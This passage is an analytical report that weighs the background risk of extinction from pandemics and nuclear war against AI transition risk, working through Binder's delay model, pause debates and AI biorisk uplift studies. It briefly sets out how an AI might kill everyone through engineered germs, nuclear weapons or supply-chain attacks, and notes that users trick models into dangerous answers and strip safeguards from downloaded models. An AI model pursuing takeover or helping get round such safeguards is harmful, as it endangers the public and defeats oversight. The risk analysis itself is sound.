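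These figures also give a minimum for expected deaths. A 0.3% annual chance of an event that kills at least 82 million people amounts to at least 250,000 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' forecasts give about the same minimum, with 190,000 from epidemics that kill at least a tenth of humanity and 63,000 from smaller ones that still kill more than 1% (own calculation: 0.0232% × 820 million + 0.0765% × 82 million). The match is partly luck, because the historical figure counts even the Black Death as if it had killed only 1%. The superforecasters' minimum is no lower, despite modern medicine, because they add a 4% chance of an engineered epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity.

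The widest disagreement in the table is over engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from them at 0.01% and biology experts at 1%, though both groups put the risk from natural disease at 0.01% or less. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause human extinction by itself, since the disease would have to reach almost everybody and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Someone who designed a pathogen might overcome those limits. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

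The experts' 1% looks odd given their answers to more concrete questions. Compared with the superforecasters, they expected more bioweapon attacks that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050 (3.4 against 2) but fewer that kill at least 100,000, for which their median was zero. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their views on particular causes, or that the experts were thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a germ. If that route involved AI, part of their 1% may not belong in the background hazard.

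### Nuclear war

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so forecasters could not agree on a historical rate. Most started from zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted those bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. After n years without such an event, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3/n. For nuclear weapons, that gives 3/77, or 3.9% a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply similar reasoning to fossils, but 77 years is too short a record to rule out much. Every nuclear figure in the table is far below the 3.9% limit.

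Forecasters tried to learn more from near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of war then at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if he was right, and if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the chance of extinction that year was more than four times the most cautious limit for natural causes. But forecasters have to judge which incidents count as near misses and how close each came to war, and governments may still be keeping some of them secret.

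A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, used a lower threshold of more than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045. The 110 nuclear experts put the chance at 5% and the 41 superforecasters put it at 1%. Over about twenty years, that is 0.26% and 0.05% a year (own calculation). The experts thought tension between NATO and Russia was the most likely trigger.

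A nuclear war that kills 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills 800 million, but superforecasters in the later survey gave the smaller war a lower probability than the tournament's superforecasters gave the larger one. The later survey's estimate was 0.05% a year, while the tournament's was 1.83% by 2050, or 0.066% a year. The two groups were different people answering at different times, but the gap still suggests that the death toll in the question has surprisingly little effect on the answer.

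Researchers also disagree about how deadly a nuclear war would be. The main fear is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one group of modellers who estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people this way, and another group who predict much less soot and milder effects. Even in a severe nuclear winter, some people would probably survive in the southern hemisphere and on remote islands.

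This dispute accounts for much of the gap between the two groups in the tournament. The nuclear experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did. Their median estimates also imply that one in 15 such catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 for the superforecasters (own calculation).

For a short delay, the risk over the next few years matters more than the average over the century. The superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030, or 0.063% a year, which is slightly above their annual average to 2100. They put nuclear extinction by 2030 at 0.001%, or about 0.00013% a year, which is only a seventh of their average. Taken literally, their answers imply that one in 500 nuclear catastrophes before 2030 would cause extinction, compared with one in 34 after 2050. Larger arsenals or new weapons might explain some of that rise,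 although the superforecasters expected the number of warheads to grow only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. Perhaps people can't tell such small probabilities apart.

### Why the parts do not add up to the total

The superforecasters put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, but their figures for the separate causes, including 0.38% for AI, add up to only 0.47%. The gap is smaller for catastrophe, where they put the total at 9.05% and the separate causes add up to 7.98%.

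The organisers asked about the total in a separate question, so the answers did not have to match. Medians also do not add up as one person's estimates should. If three forecasters each fear a different danger, giving it 1% and the other two zero, the median for each danger is zero, yet all three forecasters put the total at 1%. This can explain only part of the gap, because medians come closer to adding up when the people who give high estimates for one danger also give high estimates for the others, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants tended to do this.

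The total also covers dangers that the separate questions left out, such as climate change and technologies that do not exist yet. Some forecasters may have added an allowance for these, as Ord does openly, and others may have rounded to 1%.

The estimated extinction risk from non-AI causes depends heavily on how it is calculated. Adding up the superforecasters' estimates for each non-AI cause gives 0.0012% a year. Subtracting their AI estimate from their stated total gives 0.62% by 2100, or 0.0080% a year, which is nearly seven times as high (own calculation). For catastrophe, the same two methods give 0.076% and 0.092% a year, so the choice of method makes little difference.

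### Why the estimates differ so much

Ord's total is higher than the tournament's partly because his definition is broader. Even so, his estimate for nuclear war is almost the same as the superforecasters', and his high total comes from engineered pandemics and from dangers without a definite cause. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised his pandemic figure as too high. Specialists at a 2008 conference, however, estimated a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes including AI, which is close to Ord's total.

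The choice of participants may also have affected the estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long taken extinction seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to believe that civilisation is in danger.

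Participants within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Even among those who gave a nonzero answer, one in twenty put the yearly chance of nuclear extinction below about 1 in 11 million, and one in twenty put it above about 1 in 1,900.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. In a separate survey of the public, the organisers found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they were asked for percentages. An employee of the institute doubted that the wording would affect experts and superforecasters as much, because they had thought about the subject before and were more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a hundredth of the effect would be larger than any gap in the table.

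Four months of argument did little to close these gaps, and Karger and colleagues write that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Someone making a forecast about 2100 faces almost no risk of that.

### What the first results say

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In 2025 the organisers compared forecasts on 38 of its 172 questions with what had happened (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). Superforecasters were as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, and both groups were far more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change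 and assuming that current trends would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The groups' medians did much better than most individuals, which is a good reason to use medians in the table. But even the medians did not clearly beat the rule that extends current trends.

Superforecasters and experts both made large errors about technology. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it has turned out to be, and they badly underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems reached on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. Since both groups misjudged AI, they could be misjudging biotechnology too, which matters because estimates of extinction risk differ most for engineered germs.

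The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their long-run forecasts. A good record on questions about 2024 therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0012% a year to the specialists' 0.020%. The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether a nuclear weapon will have killed more than 1,000 people in a single event, which superforecasters gave a 4% chance and nuclear experts 4.5%. Because the two groups nearly agree on that, the answer will do little to settle their dispute about extinction.

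## How high would those risks have to be for delay to raise the chance of extinction?

Published estimates of the background hazard of extinction run from about 0.0012% a year, the sum of the superforecasters' separate forecasts, to 0.077%, the figure from Ord, who counts every existential catastrophe. Whether delaying AI is worth the longer exposure to this hazard depends on two other numbers, the transition risk today and the rate of safety progress. Ordinary mortality doesn't enter into it, because someone who dies of cancer during the wait brings humanity no closer to extinction. (Bostrom's model counts such deaths, which is why he arrives at much shorter delays.)

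### Binder's model

Damon Binder published a simple model of the choice in 2021. In it, humanity faces some chance of extinction every year and can build a superintelligence whenever it likes. An aligned AI makes humanity permanently safe and lets it achieve its full potential, while an unaligned one leads to extinction. Binder aims only to maximize the chance of the good outcome, so he ignores differences between good futures and leaves out futures full of suffering. Attempts to build the AI may fail, but this doesn't change the decision as long as failure does little harm.

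His rule is that humanity should keep waiting as long as the relative yearly increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly background hazard. If a year of research raises that chance from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of 1.1%, waiting was worthwhile unless the background hazard was above 1.1%.

A dangerous AI can therefore be worth launching. If further research could not make the launch any safer, even a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would be better than waiting for ever, because a constant background hazard will eventually kill everyone. Binder also derives a limit on how long waiting can make sense. Research can at best make the launch perfectly safe, so the wait is too long once humanity's chance of surviving it falls below the chance of a safe launch today. With a 10% transition risk and Ord's hazard, that limit is 137 years (own calculation: −ln(0.9)/0.00077).

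### The launch threshold

To find the best date, Binder assumes that the transition risk falls by the same fraction every year. Let p₀ be the transition risk now, r the continuous rate of safety progress and h the background hazard. The chance of surviving both a wait of T years and the launch is then

e^(−hT) × (1 − p₀e^(−rT))

Write p for p₀e^(−rT), the transition risk that remains after T years. Waiting a little longer reduces the transition risk at a rate of rp. It also loses something, because humanity may die out before a launch that would have gone well, and this happens at a rate of h(1 − p). Waiting pays while the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when rp = h(1 − p), and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

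p* = h/(h + r)

If the transition risk is already below p*, launching at once is best. Otherwise the best wait is

T* = ln(p₀/p*)/r

If safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With Ord's hazard, the threshold is 0.00077/(0.00077 + 0.105), or about 0.7%, and the transition risk takes about 25 years to fall from 10% to that level. With the superforecasters' hazard, the threshold is 0.011%, and the fall from 10% takes about 65 years.

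The table repeats this calculation for each set of estimates, first with a transition risk of 10% and then with the source's own forecast for AI. The last column uses that forecast to give the slowest safety progress at which some delay would lower the chance of extinction. All results are this report's own calculations.

| Source of estimates | Background hazard per year | Launch threshold | Best wait from 10% | Own forecast for AI | Best wait from own forecast | Slowest useful safety progress |
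|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.077% | 0.73% | 25 years | 10% | 25 years | 0.69% a year |
| Specialists | 0.020% | 0.19% | 38 years | 3% | 26 years | 0.65% a year |
| Superforecasters, sum of causes | 0.0012% | 0.011% | 65 years | 0.38% | 34 years | 0.30% a year |
| Superforecasters, stated total minus AI | 0.0080% | 0.076% | 46 years | 0.38% | 15 years | 2.1% a year |

The length of the wait is a poor guide to how much it improves the chance of survival. On Ord's figures, waiting 25 years raises that chance from 90% to 97.4%, and the first ten years alone raise it to 95.8%. On the superforecasters' figures, waiting 34 years raises it only from 99.62% to 99.95%.

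Waiting too long also lowers the chance of survival much less than launching too early. Under Ord's estimates, waiting until the transition risk fell to 0.1% would take 44 years and still leave a 96.6% chance of survival.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival would accept a higher transition risk than is best for humanity. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, perhaps because of a nuclear-armed rival, it would launch once the transition risk fell below about 9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. A technique that lowers the risk from 12% to 8% might persuade that government to launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

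### Forecasts of extinction caused by AI

Hadshar reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. Sceptics on the teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach, and people would fight back. Others answered that an AI could use engineered germs, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

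Participants also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, so their forecasts are not quite transition risks, which assume that the AI is launched. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to suppose that general AI had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. With those figures as the starting risks, the best waits in the table's second and third rows lengthen to 33 and 43 years (own calculation).

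Another reason the forecasts may be too low is that they already allow for safety research before the launch, whereas p₀ is the risk of launching today. But even a large error in p₀ changes the answer only moderately. If safety improves by 10% a year, doubling p₀ adds less than seven years to the best wait.

Mixing sources matters more. Combining Ord's background hazard with the superforecasters' AI forecast implies that humanity should launch at once, because the forecast of 0.38% is below the threshold of 0.73%. Yet taking both estimates from Ord, or both from the superforecasters, implies waiting for decades. Ord thinks that engineered germs and AI are both dangerous, while the superforecasters think that extinction from either is unlikely. A person can consistently agree with Ord about germs and with the superforecasters about AI, but needs a reason for trusting each on one danger and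 not the other.

If the estimated risk from AI is low enough, that alone implies that delay would raise the chance of extinction. Hadshar lists an estimate by a forecaster named Fodor, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, which is below every threshold in the table.

### McAleese's analysis

McAleese makes a similar comparison without a formula for the best date. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He points out that Ord's 10% already assumes people will work hard on the problem, and they had done only a little of that work by 2022. He expects the risk to fall steadily by about one percentage point a year, so solving alignment would take about fifty years. He writes that early progress might be easier than later progress, but that more researchers will join and their experiments will become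 more relevant as real systems come to resemble the first superintelligence. He calls his numbers very uncertain and hopes they are right to within a factor of ten.

McAleese adds up Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage and gets a risk of 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from research. He thinks that if those were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

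McAleese's 0.003% is much lower than the 0.077% in the table because he treats future technologies separately. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen and other human-made dangers come to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese regards these dangers mostly as transition risks that come with each new technology, and considers them the best reason to hurry, since a superintelligence that came first could help people handle them.

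Suppose a single technology brings the whole 8% risk at once and an aligned superintelligence would remove it. With McAleese's starting risk of 50%, launching superintelligence just before the technology arrives gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. Launching afterwards gives it 92% of whatever the chance of a safe launch has become, so about four and a half years of extra research offset the danger. If the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, offsetting the danger takes more than 14 years (own calculations). Putting AI first is therefore more attractive to people who already think AI is fairly safe.

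McAleese notes that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to slow all dangerous technologies together and speed up protective ones, but admits that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

### The hazard that would make delay a mistake

The same formula can show how dangerous the world would have to be for a particular delay to backfire. Suppose that ten years of waiting would cut the transition risk from 10% to 5%. The chance of a safe launch rises from 90% to 95%, so the delay lowers humanity's chance of survival only if the background hazard is above

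ln(0.95/0.90)/10 = 0.54% a year

which is some seven times Ord's figure, 27 times the specialists' and more than 450 times the superforecasters' (own calculation). A hazard that high, if it lasted, would mean a 42% chance of extinction within a century from causes other than AI. Hardly anyone who has published an estimate believes that.

On Ord's figures, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk from 10% to anything below 9.3%. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches much the same conclusion in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He rounds the background risk up to 0.1% a year, so delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He thinks this would be quite easy, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

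His main doubt is whether the background risk will stay so low. AI itself may put biological weapons within reach of more people before defences improve, and a pause would then prolong an unusually dangerous period. The average over a century doesn't rule this out. In the ten-year example, the yearly risk during the pause would still have to exceed 0.54% for delay to raise the chance of extinction.

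A disaster short of extinction could also increase the risk from AI by leaving it in less careful hands. In a discussion under Grace (2025), *Winning the power to lose*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of such a shock at around 1% a year in a world whose governments were taking strong action on AI safety. Not every such shock would be fatal, so he would accept about 0.1% of extra existential risk to avoid a year's delay. Using 0.1% as the background hazard in Binder's formula gives a threshold of 0.94%, not far above Ord's.

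Carlsmith also draws a lesson from this for supporters of a pause. Some of them would keep it in force until someone proves that AI is safe or almost every expert agrees that it is. That could mean waiting through years in which the background risk exceeds the risk that the extra research removes.

### How much safety does waiting buy?

The case for hurrying revives if research makes little difference. With a transition risk of 10% and Ord's hazard, waiting fails from the first day if safety progress is below about 0.7% a year:

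r < h(1 − p₀)/p₀ = 0.00077 × 0.9/0.1

At that speed, a year of work would reduce the transition risk only from 10% to 9.93%. That seems like a very small reduction to require, but nobody has measured safety progress, and some opponents of a pause think progress during a pause would be close to zero or even negative.

Matthew Barnett, who describes himself as on the accelerationist side, argued in the discussion under Grace's post that a one-year pause would achieve little. He wrote that safety researchers learn from how people use real systems, and that a pause would interrupt this learning. He put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%. With Ord's hazard, a one-year pause would be worthwhile on extinction grounds if it lowered that risk to 3.92% (own calculation). Beyond extinction, Barnett also fears the authority that governments would need to enforce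 a pause, and he gives great weight to people, such as ageing parents, whom earlier medical advances might save.

Greenblatt replied that the benefit depends on timing. He would slow down when AI becomes able to do all the work of safety researchers, and then only if its abilities were about to improve very quickly. Without a slowdown, people might have a few months to study such systems, with perhaps 7% of the effort going into safety. Two extra years, with 70% of the effort on safety, would give them about ten times as long and ten times the share of effort. He guessed that this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or a third. Over two years, that is safety progress of 29% or 18% a year (own calculation), far above the 0.7% at which delay begins to reduce overall risk. Companies could keep finding new uses for existing AI during the slowdown, which would preserve some of the experience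 that Barnett thinks a pause would destroy.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. His scenarios also differ in how much developers and governments care about safety, so time doesn't explain the whole difference. In the earlier discussion, he thought that only about one takeover in four would end in extinction.

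*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that waiting until AI can help with safety would make a pause harder. An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research that makes AI more powerful, and it will probably be better at capabilities research because results there are easier to measure. Secret projects also become harder to catch if one person with a recent model can do what once took a team of experts. An earlier pause avoids these difficulties but leaves researchers with only weaker systems to study.

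Nora Belrose makes a more damaging objection in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thinks a pause makes sudden jumps in ability more likely, and that nearly all the danger comes from such jumps because they leave people less time to see what an AI is doing and correct it. Better algorithms may build up during a pause, alongside the hardware overhang that McAleese describes. One reader replied that progress after a pause might catch up only gradually and partially. Another thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up institutions that kept limiting the risk afterwards.

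If safety progress cuts transition risk by 10% a year, a ten-year delay would lower it from 10% to 3.5%. Under Ord's estimate of the other risks, a sudden restart would have to make the launch about 2.7 times as dangerous to cancel this benefit (own calculation: 9.3/3.5). That is possible, but Belrose would need to show that the effect is that large.

Long delays may also be impossible to enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He adds that a real pause would probably slow the improvement of algorithms, and that a large coalition that controlled the supply of chips could hold back dangerous systems for at least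 a few years. But he considers a pause of several decades very hard to sustain. If he's right, the 25-year delay in the table is out of reach, although on Ord's figures the early years of delay bring the most benefit.

Politicians might also pass the wrong sort of pause. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, criticises a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* discusses the worry that such a law would ignore extinction and so lack essential parts, such as export controls and limits on how companies use AI internally. A reader of *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* pointed out that the bill does ban exports of advanced American AI chips. That addresses the worry about export controls, but a company could still use its existing data centres to develop more powerful systems.

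Some people who want to slow AI are not asking for a long halt. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* discusses a 2026 letter whose signatories mostly want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents envision, but not explosively faster. Delaying that explosive progress by six months would add very little background risk. With Ord's estimate of background risk and a 10% transition risk, the delay would reduce overall risk if it lowered the transition risk by more than 0.035 percentage points (own calculation).

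People inside the companies have begun to say they need time. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes developers will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. The argument for delay depends most on how quickly the risk would fall, which he does not estimate.

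### If a safe launch leaves some danger

Binder and McAleese both assume that an aligned superintelligence would end every other threat to humanity's survival. This assumption favours acceleration because it counts the whole background hazard against delay. If a safe launch removed only half of that hazard, only that half would count against delay, since humanity would face the rest either way. With Ord's figures, the threshold then falls from 0.73% to 0.36% and the best wait grows from 25 years to 31 (own calculation, replacing h with h/2). If a safe launch removed none of it, delay would never raise the chance of extinction as long as research kept making progress. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to make civilisation much more secure in the end, but it wouldn't surprise him if the first years after a safe launch were still dangerous.

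## Does more capable AI lower the other risks or raise them?

The case for hurrying assumes that advanced AI would remove the background hazard. How much it could remove depends on whose estimates are right. Nuclear weapons account for about two-thirds of the superforecasters' background hazard of catastrophe and pathogens for nearly all the rest, so an AI that ended pandemics but couldn't prevent war would leave most of the danger in place. Engineered pandemics make up 44% of Ord's background hazard and nuclear war little more than 1%, so on his estimates an AI that was good at biology would remove much more of it (own calculation from the yearly rates given earlier).

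### Pandemics

AI can help at several points in an epidemic by analysing the genes of a new germ, spotting odd patterns in hospital records and proposing vaccines and drugs. According to the World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026), AI is already cutting the time needed to sequence genomes and monitor pathogens from weeks to hours. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million from public funds and company commitments.

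Faster analysis helps only if the later steps keep up. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time. A better AI couldn't have saved much time on the two-day design stage, though it might have shortened the trials, for example by predicting the right dose.

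Many of the other weak points are financial and organisational. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, discusses how to finance and govern a monitoring system and strengthen supply chains. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argues that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because its help with laboratory work may improve as quickly as computing does, while the physical equipment for defence improves more slowly. A superintelligence might ease these limits by running factories itself or by making governments rich enough to pay for everything, but people would then have to wait for the factories as well as the AI.

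### Nuclear war

AI could make an accidental war less likely. In 1983 sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI that compared satellite and radar data might catch such errors more reliably. AI could also search satellite photographs for hidden missiles, which would make arms treaties easier to enforce, and it could advise leaders, as Bostrom hopes.

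The main obstacle to disarmament, though, is distrust. Leaders already know that a nuclear war would be ruinous, but they keep their weapons because they fear what their rivals might do. An AI's advice won't ease that fear unless both sides believe it. A superintelligence could perhaps find a way to stop all nuclear missiles, but a country whose rival was about to gain that power might attack first.

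Weaker AI could also raise the danger. If it became good at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, governments might fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack and plan to fire them early. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even under that agreement, a president could order a launch because an AI had wrongly reported an attack.

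Nobody has good evidence on how these effects balance. This is a serious gap for anyone who accepts the superforecasters' figures, because most of the background hazard they estimate comes from the danger AI is least certain to reduce.

### Asteroids and eruptions

AI could search telescope images for the large asteroids that astronomers haven't yet found. Astronomers found the other 95% without general AI, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Finding the rest and deflecting any that threaten Earth mostly requires telescopes, rockets and funding.

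No one knows how to stop a very large volcanic eruption. AI might give earlier warning or help farmers grow food with less sunlight, but people would survive the failed harvests mainly on food stored beforehand. Eruptions and other natural causes besides disease matter little to the argument about delay, because together they make up less than 1% of the superforecasters' background hazard of catastrophe.

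### Can AI help people to cause an epidemic?

A Google DeepMind researcher cited by Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a bioweapon. Scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, sees this as a reason to build several layers of defence now. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people hid their countries while asking its model Claude how to enhance pathogens or toxins.

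Such incidents don't show how much the risk has grown. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, which can include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

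The experts then imagined that language models, the AI behind chatbots, had gained particular abilities. For several of these abilities, their median estimate rose to 1.5%. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* notes that the median respondent expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

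### The laboratory trial

A person who can get good answers about virology still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a lesson in using AI.

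Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI.

There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members grew the cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

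AI helps novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people acquire only by practice. If so, better chatbots would not add much to the danger.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause, based on the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 chose correctly. The others often chose wrongly because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 (41%) then succeeded in the lab, so lack of practice was a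 smaller barrier than the headline result suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

Trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices do. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates or similar training on planning tasks. Those who used AI scored 0.64, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans had flaws that would probably have stopped them from working. No comparable trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work.

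### How the forecasts changed

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

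The same people put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again knowing the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Almost half left their forecasts unchanged.

That first 0.3% is surprising because the forecasters gave it after o3 had passed the virology test, and the earlier panel had said that passing it would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, but the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the later estimate should if anything have been higher. Perhaps the earlier experts expected an AI that could pass the test to be more useful in a laboratory than it proved to be.

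Both panels nevertheless expected the risk to rise if AI gave many more people real laboratory skills. Parry's forecasters said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, and at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The earlier experts had put it at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus.

They also thought safety measures would undo most of this increase. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and stopped users from tricking the models into giving dangerous answers, and if the law made companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (own calculation: 0.85/0.95). The conditions on AI models will be hard to meet, because people have already downloaded capable models such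 as DeepSeek's and can cheaply remove their safeguards.

### Attacks by one person

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how many people would die in attacks by individuals or very small groups, a number that can't be worked out from the chance of exceeding 100,000 deaths alone. He started with the number of people with various levels of scientific training, then estimated what share could make a virus, what share would avoid being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. He assumed that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which might kill 2.5 million people.

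Righetti then supposed that AI let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack. In that scenario, the number of people able to make such a virus rises from 89,000 to about 980,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Nothing in the laboratory trial, on which Righetti also worked, suggests that mid-2025 models gave anything close to that much help.

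| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance with the AI ability | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | At least 1,200 (own calculation) |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | The same, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | Unknown, since damage alone can qualify |
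| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6,000 |

Each figure in the last column is tiny compared with ordinary mortality. Righetti's figure of 12,000 is about the number of people who die every two hours. His estimates are very uncertain, but even the top of his range with AI help, 305,000 deaths a year, is 0.5% of all yearly deaths (own calculation). Anyone who objects that accelerationists overstate the importance of rare disasters has to apply the same standard here. If lone attackers were the only danger from AI, a small improvement in medicine would outweigh that danger.

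But Righetti left out attacks by states, and his plausible range for a single epidemic stops at about 10 million deaths. A catastrophe would kill at least 80 times as many. We can't use his figures to estimate how much AI adds to the chance of one.

### Cyberattacks

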